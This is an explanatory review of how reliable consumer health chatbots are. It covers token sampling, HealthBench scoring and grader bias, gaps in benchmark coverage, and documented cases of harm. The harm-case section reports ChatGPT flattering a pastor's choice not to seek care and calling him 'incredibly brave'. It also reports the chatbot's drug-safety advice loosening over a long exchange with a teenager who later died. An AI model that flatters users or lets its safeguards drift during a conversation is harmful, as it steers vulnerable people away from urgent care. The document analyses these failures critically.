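# Evaluating the reliability of AI systems that give health advice in real use

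## Health chatbots and what it means for them to be reliable

A health chatbot is a conversational AI system that members of the public ask about their health. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and others are dedicated health products. People use both to look for the cause of a symptom, understand a lab result or decide whether to see a doctor.

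A health chatbot's reliability in use is how often, under ordinary conditions, people who consult it end up with correct and safe advice that they can act on. This is a broader measure than the number of answers a grader would mark correct. It counts a medically correct answer as a failure if a frightened reader misunderstands it, and also counts as a failure a sound answer to a question that left out the main symptom.

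### How a chatbot produces an answer

Health chatbots run on a language model, a large neural network that has learned statistical patterns from text. The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

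A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. For example, if the only possible continuations at temperature 1 are "heartburn" at 80% and "angina" at 20%, "angina" comes up about 6% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 33% at temperature 2. The usual default is 1, and *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports that most public chat interfaces use it too. Each pick changes the text on which later picks depend, so one early difference can make two answers to the same question increasingly different.

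How much a chatbot's answers vary depends on what one compares. Dalla Pria and colleagues asked two models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, adapted from Reddit discussions, 30 times each, and then again in five rewordings. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gist was mostly stable. However, two texts whose lists have nothing in common would still score 0.5 on this scale, and two long answers can match almost perfectly overall but differ in the one sentence about when to call an ambulance.

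Answers to the same question vary more when their medical details are compared. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 real patients' questions to OpenAI's models three times by each of several routes. They listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals that appeared in each answer but not in the question. Two answers to the same question by the same route shared only about 62 to 66% of the items that either one contained.

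Besides chance, a chatbot's answer depends on all the text the model receives, and the user's question may be a small part of that. Companies place their own instructions ahead of the question, mostly out of the user's sight. Researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface, or API, where those instructions are absent unless the researcher writes some. Pu and colleagues left them blank and found that GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 54% of runs, compared with 76% in the ordinary ChatGPT app and 91% in its health feature. With GPT-5.4 the gap reversed, to 77% through the API and 52% in the app. Medical content differed less than manner between these ways of reaching the model. But a follow-up question often brings a missing symptom to light, and nobody could have predicted the direction of the gap from one model version to the next. Outsiders also can't tell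 how much of the gap the hidden instructions explain, because OpenAI does not document the app's settings in enough detail.

Memory adds material from earlier conversations. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wellness coach, Ask Coach, that turns a user's remarks into short standardised notes, checks new notes against old ones for duplicates and conflicts, and then filters them for relevance and age before use. A question about poor sleep might retrieve a note that the user watches television late at night. Two people who type identical words can therefore get different answers. In ChatGPT, the difference also depends on the subscription, because free users' answers draw on a reduced set of past chats, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

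Web search adds retrieved pages to the model's input, but the selection is unstable. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question with search switched on, any two answers shared only 17 to 18% of their cited pages. Connected medical records supply facts that the user might forget, such as a medication or an old test result, but they can also be wrong. For example, a record may still list a drug that the patient has stopped taking.

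### The products and their users

The definition of a health chatbot excludes two related kinds of system that often come up in arguments about chatbots. The first is the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results, which a person can read without having decided to consult an AI. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a *Guardian* investigation that found potentially harmful errors in Google's summaries on pancreatic cancer and liver tests. Search summaries may well reach more people than chatbots do: YouGov found that 24% of Americans turn first to a search engine for health information and 8% to an AI tool. The second is tools for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, which gives doctors short answers with citations, and Oracle Clinical Assist, which drafts their visit notes. A trained reader interprets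 the output before it reaches the patient, so good results with doctors do not carry over to the public.

ChatGPT Health is a dedicated health product built into a general assistant. OpenAI opened it on 7 January 2026 to a small group from a waitlist, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own files and memories. Users could connect Apple Health, other wellness apps and, in the United States, their medical records. They could also write standing instructions, such as to keep sensitive topics out of the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps. OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

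Among people with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So when OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT to US adults on 23 July, on the web and iOS, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, not just those in the separate space. By default, ChatGPT asks permission first. At launch, free users had only GPT‑5.5 Instant, while paying users also had the stronger GPT‑5.6 Sol.

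A study of the early version of "ChatGPT Health" tested a feature that its own users did not reach in most of their health conversations. Even after the July release, Pu and colleagues could not get the health feature to activate for eight of their 50 questions. All eight were about someone other than the person typing, as when a parent asks about a child.

OpenAI publishes the largest usage figures. In January 2026, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that healthcare made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages and that over 40 million people asked about it every day. The company's launch announcement that month said over 230 million people asked health and wellness questions each week. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated that number on 18 June, and by 23 July OpenAI's figure was more than 300 million. None of these announcements defines a health question,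 so the increase could reflect growth, a new count or a wider definition.

OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it sets at 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine of every 24, so about 63% of conversations would fall outside them even if people asked at an even rate around the clock. The figure is therefore little evidence of a surge at night, but it does mean that in most of these conversations, the user could not ring a clinic to check the answer.

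Independent surveys confirm that use is common, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing symptoms, which is hard to distinguish from diagnosis, a use OpenAI says its product is not for. 15% of adults use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that the share of adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

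### From question to outcome

An invented case shows how many things have to go right for a health chatbot to be reliable. Daniel is 58 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. On a Sunday evening his chest feels tight and his left arm aches. These symptoms can mean a heart attack, so the safe advice is to call an ambulance.

*What he reports.* Daniel has just eaten, so he tells the chatbot he has a burning feeling in his chest and asks what to take for heartburn. He doesn't mention the discomfort in his arm, which he puts down to gardening. If he has connected his records, the chatbot may also have information about his blood pressure tablets, but the records won't include the arm discomfort.

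*What the model infers.* Heartburn is a reasonable interpretation of his words alone. The model could get the missing information by asking him about other symptoms, but whether it asks depends partly on which version he is using and how he accesses it.

The chatbot now has to do triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Its recommendation, such as self-care, a routine appointment or the emergency department, is called the disposition. Telling Daniel to take an antacid and see how he feels tomorrow would be under-triage, advice less urgent than his case requires. Sending everyone with heartburn to hospital would be over-triage, which has its own drawbacks. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial reports a study in which chatbots suggested that heartburn was likely to be benign without considering the patient's history.

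The answer can help Daniel only if he reads and understands it. If it first mentions heart attacks in the fifth paragraph, below the advice about antacids, he may stop reading at the second and miss the warning. Chatbots can be much more accurate alone than the people using them. The same editorial cites a trial in which chatbots alone reached 95% diagnostic accuracy, while people using them identified the condition in 35% of cases.

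After reading the chatbot's answer, Daniel might call an ambulance or wait, or his wife might drive him to hospital regardless of its advice. In a KFF poll published in March 2026, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the previous 30 days because of what the AI told them. Neither figure distinguishes people who rightly stayed at home with a cold from those who stayed at home with symptoms like Daniel's.

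*What happens to him* depends partly on what is causing the pain. It may turn out to be heartburn, in which case poor advice did no damage, or he may have a heart attack in the night.

A high score at one point in this sequence can mislead because errors can occur at every step. If each of the five steps before the outcome went right 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, all five would go right only 77% of the time. In real cases, some errors get corrected, since a good follow-up question can make up for a bad report and a worried spouse can overrule a bad answer. Still, most evidence on health chatbots comes from testing one or two steps without testing the others.

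| Kind of evidence | Where it measures | What it takes for granted or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of diagnostic questions (a fixed test with a scoring rule) | What the model infers | A complete and accurate report from the patient |
| Physician-written rubric (weighted criteria for scoring an answer) | What the answer says | That the reader understands it and acts on it |
| Triage test on vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) | What the model infers; the disposition in the answer | The patient's own wording, and everything after the answer |
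| Production monitoring (a company's automatic checks on real conversations) | What answers say to actual users | Symptoms the user never typed, and events after the chat |
| Trial in which people use a chatbot on an invented case | The report, the answer, the person's understanding and intended action | Real pain and fear, and real outcomes |
| Survey | What people recall doing | Whether the advice was right |
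| Incident reports, medical case reports and lawsuits | What happened to particular people | The denominator: how many conversations the failures came out of |

People who start from different rows of this table reach different conclusions. OpenAI says the advice is already good and improving, based on physicians' grades of answers and its own monitoring of live traffic. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial takes the view that chatbots are causing harm because their answers are often misleading or dangerous and reach very large numbers of people. Pu and colleagues argue that current tests cannot show which view is right, because the model that outside auditors can test may differ from the product that patients use.

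## The case that health chatbots already give good advice

Developers argue that many people who ask a chatbot about their health have nobody better to ask at that moment, and that chatbots' answers now compare well with what physicians write. OpenAI has published the most evidence for both claims.

### What people would otherwise do

Daniel, the man with a burning feeling in his chest, types his question on a Sunday evening. His other options are to use a search engine, ask his wife, go to an emergency department he doesn't think he needs, or go to bed. Comparing the chatbot with a good doctor who has time to examine him would be unfair, because no such doctor is available to him. If chatbots get more people like him to hospital in time than those other options do, they do good even while making mistakes a doctor would avoid.

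Distance makes it harder for some people to get medical care. OpenAI examined four weeks of messages in late 2025 from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, and counted over 580,000 about health each week. Even in Wyoming, where the share was highest, only about 4% of health messages came from such places.

Availability outside clinic hours probably matters to more people. OpenAI's own figure for conversations at those times is weak evidence of this. But *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which use peaked in the evening. It also cites survey evidence that uninsured people disproportionately use AI for health, often because care is hard to reach or afford.

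OpenAI gives the example of Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco and asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia after her mother suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found that it was high, went to hospital and later recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. The family had underestimated the urgency, and ChatGPT's warning corrected that. But OpenAI chose this example itself, and one case can't show how often chatbots help in this way.

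The access argument depends on a comparison OpenAI has not published. Its data show when and where people ask, but not what they would have done without a chatbot or how they fared afterwards. Gallup's survey found that some people had skipped a doctor's visit because of the AI's advice, and for them the advice has to be as good as the visit they gave up. Tangermann reports in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* that *Nature Medicine* has argued that evidence of AI tools creating value for patients remains scarce. Limited access to care lowers the standard a chatbot has to meet for many users, but somebody still has to measure whether its advice meets that standard.

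### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main public measure of quality is HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. Some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people probing models for weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI selected the conversations partly for difficulty.

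The model under test reads a conversation and writes one reply to the user's last message. Physicians have already written a rubric for that particular conversation. Across the benchmark there are 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. A criterion carries up to 10 points if it describes something a good answer does, and a penalty of up to 10 if it describes a fault. A second model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, then reads the reply and decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for the conversation is:

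score = points of all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose physicians have written four criteria for Daniel's question. The chatbot tells him in plain words that he has heartburn and should take an antacid, but adds that he should call an ambulance if the pain spreads or doesn't pass.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | 10 |
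| Asks about other symptoms, such as pain in the arm | +7 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain words | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| States that the cause is heartburn | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 7 of a possible 22 points, or 32%. Meeting a negative criterion means committing the fault, and without that fault the reply would have scored 15/22, or 68%. A different reply that asks about his arm in plain words, doesn't name a cause, and never mentions an ambulance would score 12/22, or 55%, well above the reply that told him when to call one. Physicians set the weights, so they can weight a dangerous omission heavily, but because the points are added together, good conduct elsewhere can still make up for it.

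Some of the actual rubrics are stricter than this invented one. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show one for a clinician whose haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment. A response gets 10 points for telling the user, in the first sentence or two, to call for help, 7 for replacing fluids and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's assistant, which mentioned fluids but left out both the call for help and the dose, so it scored −3 out of 25 by the standard formula. Negative scores like this lower the average over all conversations, and only that final average has a floor at zero, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test.

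A HealthBench score of 60% therefore means that the model earned, on average, 60% of the available points, not that 60% of its answers were right. Points are given for everything from a correct dose to a suitable level of detail. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% the quality of communication and 4% following instructions. Whether a frightened reader would understand the answer matters a good deal in real use, but it falls mostly within the 8% for communication.

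Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0%, the later reasoning model o3 scored 59.8%, and GPT-5 with reasoning, from August 2025, scored 67.2%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same three models scored 0%, 31.6% and 46.2%. The questions and the scoring rule stayed the same, so the higher scores are good evidence that the written answers improved, at least by the physicians' criteria.

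### The worst of several answers

Average scores don't show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. HealthBench includes a measure of this, in which the model answers each question several times and only the lowest score counts. With 16 attempts, the worst score was up to a third below the average, according to TechRound. A model that averages 60% could therefore have a worst score of about 40%.

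The average describes well enough what one user can expect, because that user sees only one answer. But the worst case matters because many people ask nearly the same question. If 5% of a chatbot's answers to Daniel's question don't mention an ambulance, and 16 people in his position ask it, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

The measure still counts points, so the worst of 16 answers may have scored low because it omitted an emergency warning or because it was too technical. HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations, is more useful here because it keeps only 34 kinds of behaviour that physicians strongly agreed were important. On this subset, OpenAI reports 88.7% for GPT-4o and 95.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The failure rate on these behaviours fell from about 11% to 4%, which is probably the most reassuring result in the HealthBench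 data. Both figures are averages, however, and depend on the grader.

### The developer sets the test and supplies the grader

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, chose its own model GPT-4.1 as the grader, and sells several of the models that score highest on it. In its defence, OpenAI checked the grader and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This makes arbitrary grading unlikely, but the scores could still depend on which model does the grading.

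Inspect Evals reran HealthBench on samples of 250 conversations with a smaller grader, GPT-4o mini. o3 scored 50.5%, compared with the 60% that OpenAI had published, and the standard error of about 2 points is too small to explain the gap. On the Consensus subset, the error rate of o1, an older OpenAI model, was 20% instead of 8%. Scores on the Hard subset were higher than in the original results, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 20.5% instead of 2%. Besides the grader, the reruns differed in using a sample of the conversations and a different version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had withdrawn the original. On the main test, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the same order as before. HealthBench can therefore help to show which of two models writes better answers, but it is a poor guide to how often the advice is safe, because o1's error rate more than doubled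 in the rerun.

Reviewers for *Nature Medicine* made a broader objection when Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues used HealthBench to compare general models with two AI tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the arrangement circular because a company's grader is likely to favour the style the company trains its own models to use, especially on subjective matters such as tone and how uncertainty is expressed. The reviewer added that the questions are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. A second reviewer thought it highly likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench to develop later models, but offered no direct evidence.

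Vishwanath and colleagues replied with new data. They replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also collected 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to an AI model during their work. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the clinical tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24. All twelve physicians ranked the general models higher.

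This is stronger evidence than any HealthBench score, and the first reviewer said it should be the paper's main evidence. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence later criticised the published paper, partly by arguing that models had already seen the benchmark questions. That is a fair objection to HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the 100 questions that had never been public. The new data don't cover the general public, because clinicians wrote the questions and judged whether the answers were clear.

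### Comparisons with physicians

OpenAI also tested physicians on HealthBench. Those working without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, and those models alone scored 49%. OpenAI warned against reading much into these results, because doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. The short reply that a busy doctor would send also loses points, because the rubric has nearly ten criteria and two fifths of them are about completeness.

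HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, compares chatbots with doctors more fairly. Its 525 cases, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations between physicians and chatbots, cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third come from doctors who were trying to make the model fail, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The scoring adjusts for answer length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, because longer answers can sway an automatic grader.

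Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for professionals, scored 59.0. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (May 2026) reported 62.7 for a system built by their company, TietAI, but noted that its lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is within the margin of error.

The same paper shows how much the test's set-up matters. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends a follow-up, such as a request to put the foods allowed on a diet into a table. The standard software passes on only the last message, so the model receives a request for a table with no mention of the diet. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, their score rose by 5 points with one grader and 6 with another. Changing the grader from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro added about 3 points to the final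 system's score. GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians is 4.4 points. Nobody has shown that the set-up produced that lead, but choices that most readers of a headline score never hear about can change a score by at least as much. ChatGPT for Clinicians has a larger lead, but it is not the product that the public uses.

A comparison that OpenAI published in June 2026 is much closer to public use. Physicians wrote replies to "representative health conversations" with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these replies with those of several ChatGPT models, reviewing 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT‑5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, higher than both the physicians and the older models. It also found that GPT‑5.5 Instant less often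 missed a red flag or a needed referral, failed to ask for necessary context, or ignored what care was available locally.

If these results hold up, they are impressive, because they concern the free product and the errors that do the most damage. Missing a red flag is exactly the failure that would hurt Daniel. OpenAI supports them with a reported 71% fall in flagged factual errors in live traffic. But its account of the comparison leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it:

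- how it chose the conversations, and what it takes "representative" to mean;
- whether the panel knew, or could guess from the style, which replies came from a model;
- how large the advantage was, and how often the panel members agreed with one another;
- whether the panel came from the same network of physicians whose feedback OpenAI uses to define a good answer.

It also doesn't mention any adjustment for length, although OpenAI considered one necessary in HealthBench Professional.

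The sample is also small for judging rare failures. When reviewers find no serious fault in n randomly chosen answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even if all 3,500 responses had come from GPT‑5.5 Instant and every one had been safe, a rate of one dangerous answer in 1,200 would still be possible. If each of the 230 million people a week that OpenAI reported at the time asked one question, that rate would mean about 190,000 dangerous answers a week.

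The computer scientist Ehud Reiter takes a stricter view in *AI in Healthcare* (2026), arguing that benchmarks can filter out bad systems but cannot identify good ones, because medicine expects randomised trials to show that a treatment works. He is right that a score can't replace evidence about patients' outcomes. But a study in which doctors compare a chatbot's replies with doctors' replies does more than filter out bad systems, and it would be substantial evidence if its methods were published in full.

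### What the questions leave out

Even perfect grading measures performance only on the questions in the test. Rajkomar and colleagues, all Apple employees, classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench, and compared the mix of questions with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office.

| | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US office visits |
|---|---|---|
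| New or acute symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |

Only 4.6% of the questions concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Lab results appeared in 5.2%, and text copied from a medical record appeared in 0.6%, although OpenAI now invites users to connect their records. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, only 9 of them in the newest group of benchmarks, which includes HealthBench.

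Office visits are an imperfect comparison because people may well bring a chatbot different problems from those they take to a doctor, and more of them may be new symptoms that arise outside office hours. A language model also did most of the classifying, though two physicians found 97% of the labels they checked reasonable. The analysis covers what the benchmarks contain, not how well models perform. A model might handle an 80-year-old's list of medicines well, but Rajkomar and colleagues write that the benchmarks offer hardly any evidence either way.

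Benchmark conversations are also short. In 91.9% of the questions, the user writes only one message. That figure covers all six benchmarks, including some made up of search queries, which are naturally single messages. But even if every longer conversation came from HealthBench, well over half of its consumer conversations would still be single messages. In the longer ones, the earlier turns are already written and the model adds only the last reply. A chatbot can earn points for asking Daniel about other symptoms, but the test ends before he can answer, so nobody learns whether he would have mentioned his arm.

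High scores may also drop when the questions are changed slightly. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that came with medical images. They removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-5 still chose the right option 38% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Shuffling the options cut this to 32%, which suggests that the model had partly relied on familiar patterns in the answers. Shuffling did not lower accuracy when the images were included. But on a set of 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers replaced each image with one that made a different option correct.

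This is good evidence that exam scores can overstate what a model understands about a case. It is weaker evidence about health chatbots, because users rarely give them five options to choose from, and HealthBench's open-ended format removes that shortcut. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it changed the wording of written cases. When the text became emotional, GPT-5's score on the study's index fell from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop among four leading models. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 alone abandoned a judgement that had been correct. People with chest pain are often frightened and sometimes contradict themselves, so benchmark conversations in calm, consistent prose may overstate how well a chatbot would do with them. But in all four models, altered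 wording changed only about 5% of judgements about which problem was more urgent.

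## Documented cases of harm after chatbot health advice

Nobody acts on a chatbot's reply in a benchmark, so critics of health chatbots point to real people who came to harm after asking for advice, in two cases after months of conversation. The evidence for these cases varies. A published case report records what doctors observed and what the patient told them, while a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, sets out one side's allegations before a court has tested them. Two of the five cases below involve dangerous advice but no documented injury.

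| Case | Record of what the system wrote | System and current status | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with bromide poisoning | None, only his own recollection | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both withdrawn | Psychosis and three weeks in hospital |
| Scott Winters | Messages his lawyers chose to quote | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, withdrawn | Near-fatal blood clots in both lungs |
| Sam Nelson | 18 months of chat logs, which a news outlet reviewed | ChatGPT, mainly with GPT-4o, withdrawn | Death from a mixture of drugs and alcohol |
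| Tessa | A user's screenshots | Withdrawn in 2023 | None documented |
| Google's AI Overviews | Journalists' searches | Still offered, but switched off for some medical queries | None documented |

### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. Bromide is an old sedative that can cause psychosis in large amounts, and there is little doubt that it had poisoned him. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

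ChatGPT's role is much less certain. The man told his doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months. He recalled reading in the chat that bromide can replace chloride, but according to the case report, this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

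Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation, but they inferred from the dates that the man had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This shows that the model could produce an answer that someone might misuse in this way, not that the man received one. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* nevertheless states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap.

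The man had studied nutrition at college and thought of the diet as a personal experiment, so some of the faulty reasoning may have been his own. The idea of replacing salt with bromide is also much older than chatbots. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommended the substance for epilepsy and suggested that patients use it instead of salt on bread, butter and eggs. Abandoned medical advice like this survives in print, though nobody has traced the model's answer to such a text.

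OpenAI responded by referring a reporter to its terms, which say that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, though Illingworth criticised what their answers left out. The error is probably much rarer now, but such a small test can't rule it out.

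### Scott Winters and the missed embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. His account of his conversations with the chatbot comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) and consists entirely of allegations.

Winters began using GPT-4o in June 2024. That October he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT interpreted the result without telling him to see a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan. In March it wrote him a dosing schedule for supplements.

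On 8 June, a dizzy spell forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Emergency medical staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and approved of his resting in a recliner. Two days later he was so dizzy that he had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor, and it explained how to get back to his chair but did not tell him to seek help. It called his choice not to go to hospital "incredibly brave" after he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy for it.

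Hours before his collapse, he told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, which it described as "not something dangerous". On 13 July he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism, meaning blood clots had blocked arteries in his lungs. He survived, but needed rehabilitation and says he lost his career and his home.

According to the complaint, the hospital's doctors doubted that Winters had dysautonomia and concluded that the embolism had developed because he was moving too little. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks.

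If the clots formed because he spent weeks in a recliner, the advice to stay there may have helped cause the injury. If he already had clots in early June, ChatGPT missed an illness it had not caused, and the emergency staff may have missed it too. Both could be true, since small clots can make a person dizzy and sitting still can lead to more clots. Dizziness might also have kept him in the chair regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. In any case, a man who couldn't walk to the bathroom needed urgent medical attention, and in the messages quoted ChatGPT did not tell him so.

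Parts of the complaint are inconsistent or don't fit Winters's case. It alleges that reminders to see a professional "disappeared", but also describes messages from June 2025 that mentioned a neurologist and "a skilled provider". One passage alleges a "fatal injury", although Winters is alive, and another refers to delusional and conspiratorial beliefs that aren't part of his story. The lawyers seem to have reused text from other suits. These errors don't make the quoted messages less genuine, but a court would need the full conversations to judge them.

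The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people's medical decisions have more than one cause. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the company also said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. Winters is asking for damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

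### Sam Nelson's overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025. A toxicology report found alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug sold as a painkiller. Together they had probably suppressed his breathing. His mother gave 18 months of his chat logs to SFGATE, which described them in *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) four months before the family sued. The public record of what ChatGPT wrote is better than in Winters's case because someone other than the family's lawyers has examined the logs.

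In November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would produce a strong high, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and suggested he talk to a healthcare professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he replied, and closed the tab. By refusing, ChatGPT avoided giving him dangerous instructions but left him without safety information. He later came back with more questions about drugs, and by 2025 ChatGPT was giving him dosing information and helping him plan when to take them.

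Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend told ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous number of Xanax tablets. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its advice in the same exchange became looser, and it suggested ways to lower his tolerance to the drug. Later, Nelson asked whether combining Xanax and kratom could blur his vision, adding that he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT told him that this was normal with those drugs and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurred vision could have been a sign that Nelson's nervous system was beginning to shut down.

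On the night of his death, Nelson asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. But it also said Xanax could calm him, gave a dosage, and offered further help if he still felt sick after an hour.

He had been drinking, so he did not follow the advice, according to SFGATE, which weakens the claim that the advice killed him. But Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone taking kratom, so the advice was unsafe even for someone who had not been drinking. Smolin also faulted AI for failing to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

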